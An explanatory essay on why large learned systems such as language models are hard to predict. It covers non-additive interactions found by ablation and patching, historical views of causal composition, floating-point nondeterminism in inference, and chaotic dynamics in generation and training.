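# Predicting the behaviour of large learned systems when causal analysis is intractable

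## What is causal analysis of a learned system, and what does it need in order to work?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which are set by an automatic procedure called training. The largest networks, including the language models behind chat assistants, have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Nobody wrote a rule for how such a model should answer a question about tax law, so there is no rule to look up. To find out what the model will do, or why it did something, people have to investigate it, somewhat as they would an organism.

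Causal analysis is the most direct way to predict and explain a learned system's behaviour. Researchers change one part, observe the effect on the output, repeat this for the other parts, and combine the results. This works very well on machines whose parts act independently, but the parts of a large network often do not, so researchers have also looked for ways to predict and explain behaviour without accounting for every part.

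### Networks, training and language models

A network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input encoded as numbers and θ is the set of all the weights. It computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero). The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Once the network is trained, its weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the input.

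Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss, L(θ), measures how badly the network does on the training data, and gradient descent lowers it in small steps:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the loss rises by 0.2 per unit of some weight and η is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.002. The training program corrects all the weights at once in this way, repeatedly, on different batches of data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing about this process is hidden, because an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. The paper identifies complexity, rather than opacity, as the obstacle to a theory.

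A language model is a network that takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 for that token, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. To produce text, a program picks one token using the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling can produce different answers to the same question, and because each token becomes part of the next input, one different draw early on can change all the text after it.

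### Changing parts and adding up the effects

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system that leaves the rest free to respond. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists three that researchers commonly use on networks. Ablation removes a component, for instance by zeroing its activations. Patching replaces a component's activations with values from another run, and steering pushes them in a chosen direction. A component can be anything an experimenter can change separately, such as a layer, a single neuron, or an attention head (a unit that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones).

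The intervention has to change the part it is supposed to change, which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, computes the outputs of its attention heads separately, places them side by side and then multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) audited existing research code that was supposed to remove one head. The code set a head-sized slice to zero after the mixing, so it removed a blend of contributions from all the heads.

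Suppose the interventions are clean. The effects still have to be combined, and the simplest way is to add them. Write effect(A) for the performance lost when A alone is removed, and effect(A and B) for the loss when both go. The interaction between A and B is whatever addition leaves out:

I(A,B) = effect(A and B) − effect(A) − effect(B)

When I(A,B) is zero, the effects are additive, so measuring the effect of removing each part separately is enough to predict the effect of removing both. Two small examples show how this can fail. In the first, either A or B alone can do the whole job. Removing just one of them doesn't change performance, but removing both lowers it by one unit. In the second, the job needs both parts, so removing either one lowers performance by the full unit, and removing the other as well lowers it no further.

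| How A and B work together | effect(A) | effect(B) | effect(A and B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |

The joint effect is the same in every row. An analyst who adds up the separate effects would forecast no damage in the first case and twice the true damage in the second. Both cases are simple to build. Let a and b be 1 when their part is present and 0 when it is absent. The expression max(0, a + b − 1), which a single neuron can compute, makes both parts necessary, and 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) makes either sufficient. Plain a + b would be additive. The nonlinear step makes the separate effects fail to add up, but without nonlinear steps a stack of layers could do no more than one layer.

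Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates and look for them inside language models. Most searches for a circuit, the subset of components that carries out some behaviour, remove components one at a time and discard those whose removal doesn't impair the behaviour. In an OR gate, removing A has no effect, so the search discards it. B is then indispensable, so it stays. The resulting circuit works but omits half of the mechanism, and the search would have kept A instead if it had tested B first.

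One can also start with both parts missing and restore one. Restoring either part brings back the full unit in the OR case but does nothing in the AND case. Each search therefore misses the arrangement that the other detects, so Chen and colleagues propose running both and comparing the results. They acknowledge that if one search is more fine-grained than the other, the comparison classifies some purely additive connections as AND or OR.

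With two parts, A and B, a complete test takes four runs: both present, A missing, B missing, and both missing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the joint effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. With n components there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 such terms. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in all. Most of the interaction terms might be negligible, but measuring heads one at a time cannot show whether they are.

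Analysts can safely ignore interactions under some conditions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it is at most the product of three factors: how far the intervention moves the component, how far the change of input moves the rest, and how sharply the later computation curves in between. When "she" is swapped for "he" in a sentence, the first two factors are small, so the component's effect is nearly the same whichever version of the sentence the rest of the network receives. If the later computation is linear over the relevant range, the interaction is zero however large the change. Causal analysis that adds up the effects of separate components therefore needs clean interventions and either small changes or a nearly linear system. Otherwise, analysts need some reason to think that only a few interactions matter, and they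 have to measure those.

### Older versions of the problem

Philosophers and scientists encountered this problem long before neural networks existed. In "Of the Composition of Causes", a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill distinguished two ways that causes act together. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have been had the forces acted one after the other. Mill took this as the model for all cases where the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. Water, by contrast, shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and in Mill's day nobody could have predicted its properties by studying the two gases separately. Mill used this difference to explain why effects in mechanics could be calculated, while chemists had to test each new combination by experiment.

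Mill distinguished cancellation from interaction, which people still confuse. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same. The two causes have not interacted in the relevant sense, because each has the effect it would have alone, and the two effects sum to zero. Two components in a network can cancel in the same way and still be additive. Additivity can also fail without producing a new kind of effect, such as the water formed from hydrogen and oxygen. In the two-part example, all the effects are of the same kind and differ only in size.

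Mill thought the additive case was the rule and the chemical case the exception. He also thought that laws which first appear in combinations might combine additively with one another, so that the facts of physiology could follow from a few simple laws of life even if those laws never followed from the chemistry of the ingredients. It is reasonable to hope the same of networks, though each case needs evidence. Mill's experimental methods do not help here. In a later chapter of *A System of Logic*, he concedes that, for simplicity, he had described them as if every effect had a single cause and never mixed with other effects.

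The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that when causes interact, it makes no sense to ask how much each contributed to an individual result. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin was criticizing the practice of dividing human traits such as IQ into a genetic share and an environmental share. Statisticians avoid this problem by dividing up the variation in a population instead, with one term for genes, one for environment and one for their interaction. Lewontin replied that the sizes of these terms then depend on which genes and environments are common. Suppose two genotypes do equally well on average over all temperatures, but one does better in the cold and the other in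 the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the first will look better overall and the interaction term will be close to zero.

Likewise, a component's average effect over a set of prompts depends on both the component and the prompts, so a different set can give a different answer. Lewontin also anticipated the defence that additivity is a good first approximation. It is a good one near the point where it is made, but someone who tests only a narrow range, finds little interaction and declares the system additive has assumed what they wanted to show. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a bound that supports much the same point for networks.

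Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the line between effects and measurable factors, and so obscure how hard it is to get from observed differences between varieties to hypotheses about the genes and conditions behind them. The objection concerns Lewontin's illustrations more than the logic of the mortar and the bricks, and it matters less here than the difference between human traits and learned networks. Lewontin wanted the full table of outcomes for each combination of genotype and environment, but he thought it unobtainable for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. A network can be run again on the same input with any component altered, so any entry in its table can be measured, but there are too many entries to measure them all.

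Even with the table, dividing credit into shares loses information about how the parts interact. The Shapley value, a well-known rule from game theory, divides credit by averaging a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. In the two-part example, it gives A and B half a unit each when either part is sufficient, and the same when both are necessary. The division is fair in both cases, but an engineer can't tell from it whether removing one part would eliminate the effect.

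In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone who has those laws can work forwards from them and reconstruct the world. He noted that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity some 30 years before they managed to explain it. He attributed this difficulty to scale, because large collections of particles behave in ways that call for new concepts, some of which are exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Mill and Lewontin worried about adding up separate effects, but Anderson's argument holds even if every interaction is known. It applies fairly strongly to a learned system whose complete equations are stored in a file, because someone can have the equations without being able to work out what follows from them.

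### Prediction and explanation

Causal analysis promises two things at once, a forecast of what the system will do and an account of why. They can come apart.

Weather forecasting shows that prediction is possible without explanation. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes an ensemble of 32 neural networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 on past weather data. Its forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model, although the networks had almost no built-in knowledge of how weather works. Later networks have beaten the traditional models. A forecaster who relies on such a network may know that a storm is coming without knowing why. Beisbart argues that to understand why, a person needs a correct explanation, good grounds for accepting it, and the ability to reason with it.

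The reverse case is a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Researchers have assigned roles to its attention heads, including some that copy the right name to the output and backups that take over if those fail. These roles explain how the model arrives at "Mary", but they are not enough to predict how much damage removing a given set of heads will do. Adding up the heads' separate effects doesn't predict it either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a joint effect of 1.30 for eleven of these heads, while their separate effects sum to 0.67.

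In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) argues that prediction and understanding trade off against each other. Her evidence comes from devices that read a person's intended arm movement from brain activity. For almost three decades, engineers relied on a simple formula in which each neuron fires most for one preferred direction and less for others, along a cosine curve. The formula was easy to understand, though researchers now think its assumptions are false. The newer decoders are more accurate but harder to understand. Two case studies of brain-reading devices do not establish a general law, and the trade-off is limited because an explanation should let someone predict roughly what would happen if conditions were slightly different. That prediction is also the part of the explanation that an outsider can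 check, provided that someone wrote it down before seeing the result.

### Four things one might want to predict

"Predicting the model" can mean several quite different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The narrowest prediction is of a model's answer to a single question. Running the model reveals the answer, so a forecast is useful only if it comes earlier, takes fewer resources or covers more cases than a run. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by Nicholas Carlini in which people's intuitive guesses about GPT-4's performance were only marginally better than chance. It also describes earlier programs trained to predict whether a language model will succeed on a given item, one of which did so accurately across more than 100 tasks. These programs predict success or failure, but not the text of the answer.

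An average over many outputs is often easier to predict than a single output. In Anderson's example of sugar molecules, each molecule is either left-handed or right-handed. A chemist who synthesises a batch under ordinary conditions cannot predict the handedness of a particular molecule, but can say with confidence that about half will be of each kind. The average may be all that a user needs, or it may hide what matters. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares imaginary self-driving cars that perform equally well overall but differ in how easy it is to foresee their failures. If one car fails only in fog and another fails just as often with no pattern, the owner of the first can avoid its failures by staying at home when it is foggy.

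A forecast of a training run's result has to be made before the weights exist, so there is no component to ablate. Researchers can instead change the data, the size of the network, the learning rate or the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). To see the effect of a change directly, they have to train again, which is very expensive for a large model. Simon and colleagues expect theory to succeed here first with coarse statistics of training, and with average cases rather than worst-case guarantees.

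With rare events, only the worst case matters. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, a tester who tries 1,000 typical requests has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and the fault will barely change the model's average score. At ten million requests a day, the model will give about a hundred dangerous answers daily. A causal analysis based on the tester's 1,000 requests would most likely miss the fault too, because it would measure effects only in runs where the failure did not occur.

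## If a network is deterministic, why can its behaviour not simply be calculated?

A trained network is deterministic, meaning that the same weights, input and order of arithmetic always produce the same output. This holds even for a model that samples its tokens, because a computer uses a formula to generate its random draws from a seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. In one sense, then, anyone with a copy of a network can calculate what it will do by running it.

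Determinism lets an experimenter replay a run exactly, so any difference that appears after an intervention must come from that intervention. A doctor testing a drug can't do this, because nobody can observe the same patient on the same day both with and without the drug. Someone who knows which prompt a model will receive next week can also forecast the response perfectly by running the prompt today, provided the set-up doesn't change.

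Determinism doesn't provide a way to get a network's output with less work than running it, and it doesn't settle which inputs the network will receive. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for example, have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which allows roughly 4 × 10¹⁰³ different prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to run, and nobody knows which of them users will send.

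### Laplace's demon and Wolfram's automata

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in the universe at one moment. If it could also analyse all this data, it would know the future and the past with certainty. Later writers called this intellect Laplace's demon.

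Like Laplace's demon, the owner of a network has a complete set of equations, but they cover only the network. The demon's equations cover everyone in the universe, so it could work out what they would type. The demon can also calculate without limit, so Laplace did not need to consider how long the calculation would take.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram took up that question in the 1980s by studying cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change colour in steps, each according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, this produces a regular pattern related to Pascal's triangle, so a short formula gives the colour of any cell after a million steps without computing the earlier steps. Rule 30 is about as simple, but its pattern looks random and Wolfram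 found no such formula for it. He called a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it step by step.

Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common, but it is hard to prove. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell in the central column of Rule 30 always takes at least about n steps. Nobody has proved that trained networks are irreducible either, and there is some reason to doubt that they are on every input. Training fits a network to data that is full of regularities, so its answers may also have regularities that a faster method could exploit. Irreducibility also concerns only the exact outcome, so a person who needs a rough answer, or the probability of a given outcome, might get it with less computation even if the exact output had no shortcut.

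### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Even running the model is not a sure way to predict its output, because two runs on the same prompt often disagree. Commercial services return different answers with the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, set to zero. At that setting the program always takes the most probable token, so the answers should be identical.

The first difficulty is rounding, because computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and adding 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A network's layers consist largely of long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits of the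 activations.

The order in which numbers are added can change between two identical requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces this to how servers share out work. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run language models contain many cores that work at the same time. To keep them busy, the server groups requests from different users into a batch. Each core can work through whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Users can't see or control this, so the answers seem to them to vary at random, even though the server would give the same outputs if it received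 exactly the same set of requests again.

The lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking for 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The lab then switched to programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The experiment covered only one prompt and one model, but it is strong evidence about the cause, because the variation disappeared when the lab changed only the suspected source.

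In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had instead attributed the changing order of addition to thread scheduling. In their account, parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds the results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it. According to the lab, a language model's normal run contains no operations of that kind, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit every time. Yuan and colleagues' measurements are compatible with either explanation, because they varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size, all of which can change the order of addition in a repeatable way.

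Changing the hardware or batch settings can alter a model's answers enough that a user might notice. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 hardware and batch settings. One was a 7-billion-weight model that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or just under three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in wording between settings. These runs used bfloat16, a common format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven, only 2.2% of the answers differed.

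A tiny difference can change the text when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setting. Under another, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The program picked a different word each time, and the two answers diverged from there.

Engineers can remove this source of variation if they accept slower responses. In a speed test of 1,000 short answers from a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the improved order-preserving version took 42. The fix also works only among GPUs of the same design. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes getting identical bits on different designs by restricting the arithmetic to standardised operations. Such tools restore exact replay, but the model remains just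 as sensitive, so a slightly different prompt can still change its output as a rounding error did before.

### How fast small differences grow

Mathematicians measure this kind of sensitivity with the Lyapunov exponent, usually written λ. Take a system that moves in steps, start two copies of it a tiny distance d(0) apart, and follow them. After t steps the distance is approximately

d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

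while it is still small. If λ is negative, the copies converge and the system forgets the difference. If λ is positive, the difference grows exponentially on average, and a system that does this while staying within bounds is chaotic. Rearranging the formula gives the time it takes for a difference to reach some size d:

t ≈ ln(d / d(0)) / λ

Suppose λ is 0.1 per step and a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 10⁻². An error of 10⁻¹⁶, about what rounding causes in 64-bit arithmetic, has to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁴ is 32.2, so this takes about 322 steps. An error of 10⁻⁷, typical of 32-bit arithmetic, reaches that threshold in about 115. Making the initial error a billion times smaller therefore extends the forecast by about 207 steps, and another nine digits of precision would add another 207.

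Chaos is a different obstacle from irreducibility, as one simple system shows. The system repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, because a small error doubles at each step on average. Yet an exact formula gives any step without computing the earlier ones: if x(0) = sin²θ, then x(n) = sin²(2ⁿθ). The formula can be applied directly to step 1,000, but a meaningful answer requires knowing the starting value to about 300 decimal places.

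Unlike a weather forecaster, the owner of a network knows its starting state exactly. Chaos doesn't affect a prediction made by running the same program on the same input with the same arithmetic. It becomes a problem when the prediction comes from something slightly different, such as a copy on other hardware, a compressed version or a simplified theory of the network.

### Are language models chaotic?

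Part of the answer is rounding error, which can matter even in a single pass through a model. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) nudged the numbers that represent a prompt and recorded the model's final activations, just before they were turned into probabilities. They found three regimes. The smallest nudges vanish in rounding and leave every bit of the activations unchanged. Somewhat larger nudges survive, but most of the resulting change is rounding error amplified by the layers. With larger nudges still, the activations respond to the nudge itself, more in some directions than others, as the network's equations imply. More precise arithmetic moved the boundaries between the regimes without removing them.

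Islam and colleagues divided the change in the activations by the size of the nudge. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, the average ratio was in the millions but the median was zero, so most nudges did nothing and a few caused a jump. The ratios for those jumps are huge because the nudges were tiny; the largest overall change they report for either model is only about 0.015. A change of that size matters mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues constructed such a tie for the prompt "The capital of France is" and tried a fine grid of nudges, none larger than 10⁻⁸ in either direction. Neighbouring points on the grid led to different tokens about 16% of the time.

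They used 100 prompts from each of two datasets for Llama and only ten from each for the other model, GPT-OSS-20B, which is thin support for their claim that the regimes are universal. They also suggest that numerical instability explains why teams of AI agents failed on 23% to 31% of tasks in earlier studies, but they tested no agents. The clearest practical lesson is for causal analysis. Small interventions are attractive because their effects are more likely to be additive, but if an intervention is too small, the experimenter measures rounding error. In one direction where the true sensitivity was 615, a single measurement gave more than 900, while averaging over 100 slightly different runs gave about 600.

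Generating text repeats the forward pass many times, so small differences can build up. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly changed the numbers representing the prompt in a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model and let it write at temperature zero. In about 90% of cases, the original and perturbed runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their activations could even shrink. Then the runs chose different tokens, and the distance rose sharply to its limit.

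The difference between the two copies grows in jumps, rather than smoothly and exponentially as in the textbook formula. When both copies choose the same token, the next input is the same for both, and the difference survives only in what the model has stored about earlier tokens. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how far back the model could look. At some intermediate window lengths, the perturbed prompt dropped out of view before any token had changed, and the two texts never diverged. They acknowledge that the jumps prevent a robust estimate of a Lyapunov exponent for the whole process, and instead count the tokens until the texts first differ, which is more useful for prediction. Their results show that this model is sensitive to small changes, but it is less clear whether "chaos" is the right word for ordinary text generation.

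The word fits better if a loop never commits to a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studies a loop of this kind in models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Every token corresponds to a list of numbers called its embedding. Jones takes the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, and feeds that average back in:

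x(t+1) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x(t)) · eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The prompt stays fixed and each new average replaces the last one, so the input never gets longer. Ordinary generation instead adds one definite token at a time to a growing text, though some recent reasoning methods do feed averaged tokens back. Standard mathematical tools apply directly to the fixed loop.

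The loop either settles into a repeating cycle or behaves chaotically, depending on the temperature and on a steering vector added to the activations. Jones takes the most probable token at each step to see what text the loop produces. One cycle repeats "is it" endlessly. At one chaotic setting, the text switched irregularly between paragraphs that began "The question" and "The existence", and the exponent was 0.095 per step, close to the 0.1 in the example above.

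Jones then ran 192 chaotic loops and 192 periodic ones twice each in the smallest model, using 64-bit arithmetic and changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The text differed between runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. In a control that kept the shapes of the calculations fixed, every pair of runs matched to the last bit. The chaotic pairs also separated at about the time their exponents implied, although Jones made that comparison afterwards. A periodic loop shrinks rounding errors and a chaotic one amplifies them, so reproducibility depends on the model's state as well as the hardware. Periodic loops need high precision for this protection, and in bfloat16 nearly all the pairs, including the periodic ones, separated within a step or two.

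The same study contains some predictions that Jones made in advance. When a repeating cycle disappears because of a small change in the settings, the loop still slows down near the place where the cycle used to be, sometimes for a long time. Close to the point of disappearance, the motion reduces to a single number u that changes according to

u(t+1) = u(t) + aε + b·u(t)²

where ε is how far the setting has moved past that point. The coefficients a and b come from the network's own derivatives, with no fitting to observed runs. In the standard approximation, the time to get through is π/√(abε). For one cycle Jones found ab ≈ 123, so at ε = 0.00001 the formula gives about 90 rounds of the cycle, and moving four times closer to the point doubles the wait.

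Jones fixed 48 such forecasts before running the test trajectories, at four disappearances not used to develop the method. Forty-two came within one round of the measured time. The other six, all at the same disappearance, were 3% to 5% too short. So a real network can have a shortcut, at least at special points like these, where one equation in one variable can replace a calculation involving hundreds of millions of weights. Jones also proves that the loop always settles to a single state above a certain temperature, which would give a shortcut for every starting point, but the proof applies only at temperatures in the thousands. The highest temperature at which Jones saw chaos without steering was about 1.9.

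Little of this seems to carry over to ordinary answers. When Jones changed the batch size for an ordinary 7-billion-weight model working through school maths problems at temperature zero, 2.3% of the final answers changed, compared with 21% when the model reasoned in averaged tokens. With sampling, three reasoning models changed between 10% and 22% of their answers, but none of the 477 that they finished within their token limit under both batch sizes. Jones warns that this doesn't establish the rate for reasoning that completes, and with a longer limit one of the models still changed 17% of its answers. Prompts with a chaotic loop did get worse answers in normal use, but the gap disappeared when Jones accounted for how hard the problems were.

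### Training runs

Training also proceeds in repeated steps, so it can amplify small differences. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) compared training runs that were identical except for a very small perturbation. In an early phase of training, which the paper describes as chaotic, even extremely small perturbations reliably made the runs diverge to different weights. The effect faded rapidly as training went on.

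Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same thing, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the weights without affecting the output. Kwok and colleagues therefore compared the weights both directly and after matching up the neurons. They also blended the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each blend. If the loss rises partway, the two networks lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape. By these measures, the perturbations drove training towards distinct solutions.

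A new random seed disturbs training far more than this, since it usually changes all the starting weights and the order of the data. Repeating a run with a new seed will probably produce different weights, and some of the resulting abilities can differ too. A component that matters in a causal analysis of one network may therefore have no obvious counterpart in the next, even if the same people trained both on the same data.

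### Weather and climate

Meteorologists have long dealt with this problem. In the early 1960s, Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six, and it soon produced entirely different weather. Forecasts for particular days become useless after about two weeks, and better measurements extend that limit only slowly, for the reason given in the worked example. But we can still predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January. That forecast is about an average over many possible states of the atmosphere. The average depends on conditions such as sunlight, which a small error in the starting state barely affects.

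The rule 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly, behaves in the same way. After a hundred steps, an error in the sixteenth decimal place of the starting number makes the value impossible to predict. Yet for almost every starting number, the value falls below 0.25 on one third of the steps in the long run. Calculating this proportion exactly does not require following any particular sequence.

Language models show a similar contrast between individual outputs and averages. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, more than 90% of the reasoning model's MATH500 answers differed in wording between settings, but its accuracy on the whole set had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point. The 9-point figure for AIME'24 is to be expected from a small set. If each answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be about 9 points with 30 problems and 2 points with 500. Averaging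 over more runs also reduces the variation. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per AIME problem instead of 16, the same model's standard deviation between settings fell from 1.7 points to 0.4. This steadiness makes simple laws for averages possible, even when nobody can predict what a model will write next.

Predictions of averages also have limits. A climate forecast fails if the conditions change, and a model's accuracy on one kind of question may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The average can also depend on the starting point. At one setting, Jones's loop repeated "is it" forever from one start and "The existence" from another, so it had two different long-run averages. A forecaster would need to know roughly where the loop began to predict which average applied, but would not need to know it to sixteen decimal places.

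## How far do effects inside real networks fail to add up?

Interactions between components are common in the language models that researchers have tested, but their size varies widely. Removing certain attention heads together does about twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of other heads add up almost exactly. The size of an interaction depends on which components an experimenter picks, how much the intervention changes them, and even the units used to measure the output.

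### How activation patching works

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching. Take the sentence from earlier, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The output of interest is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The experiment has four steps:

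1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the output.
2. Run it on an altered sentence, such as one with three different names and no repetition, and record the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's activations with those from step 2. The later layers respond to the change.
4. Subtract the output of step 3 from the output of step 1. The difference is the component's effect.

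Ablation follows the same steps but uses a different replacement. The experimenter can replace the component's activations with zeros, their average over many prompts, or its activations on unrelated text.

A component's effect can be measured by corrupting it in the original run or by restoring it in a run on the altered sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two results differ by exactly the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it. This difference can be large. One head in the smallest GPT-2 copies the right name to the output. Restoring it in the altered run raises the output by 2.575, but corrupting it in the original run lowers the output by only 0.294. Both measurements are correct, yet the head ranks first of 144 by one and twelfth by the other.

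The choice of altered sentence affects how often this happens. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by both measurements and calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a grammar task where a single word changed from singular to plural, the correlation was 0.996. In the Mary and John task, it was 0.919 when the altered sentence swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three new ones. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, the correlation with three new names was 0.15.

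### The linear shortcut

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If a component's activations are a in the original run and a′ in the altered run, and y is the output, then

change in y ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

The derivative ∂y/∂a is the slope of the output with respect to that component's activations. One backward pass gives the slopes for every component, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass replace hundreds or thousands of runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in 2023 that this shortcut found circuits better than an established search based on exact patching.

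The estimate fails when the slope changes between a and a′. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, u), u is −1 in the original run, and the patch raises u to 2. The neuron's output rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

Estimates from a single gradient also miss interactions between components, because the estimates for separate components always add. In the example where either A or B is enough on its own, the output is flat around the point where both are present, so attribution patching correctly predicts that removing one has no effect but wrongly predicts the same for removing both. When both are needed, it predicts twice the true effect of removing both.

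*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested the shortcut on the eight previously documented backup heads in the Mary and John circuit. The score was how often a method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Attribution patching scored 0.650. Exact ablation of one head at a time scored slightly lower, at 0.603, because the backups do little while the main heads are working. Measuring how much each head's effect grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.941, or 0.938 with gradient estimates. In this test, the improvement depended on knowing which heads to remove first, and using gradient estimates barely lowered the score.

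### Pairs, larger sets and the choice of scale

In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured interactions directly by patching every pair among 36 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, and every pair among its 12 MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention). They report pronounced interactions and conclude that the near-linear behaviour described in earlier work does not hold in general.

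Some of this may come from their measure of gender bias. It takes the ratio of the probability of a continuation that goes against a stereotype to that of one that fits it. An intervention's score is the factor by which it multiplies this ratio, minus 1. If one intervention doubles the ratio, its score is 1. If a second, unrelated intervention also doubles it, the two together quadruple it and score 3. The interaction is then 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, even though the effects on the logarithm of the ratio add exactly. When Yan and colleagues patched growing sets of MLP neurons, the score rose roughly exponentially, much as it would if many independent effects multiplied.

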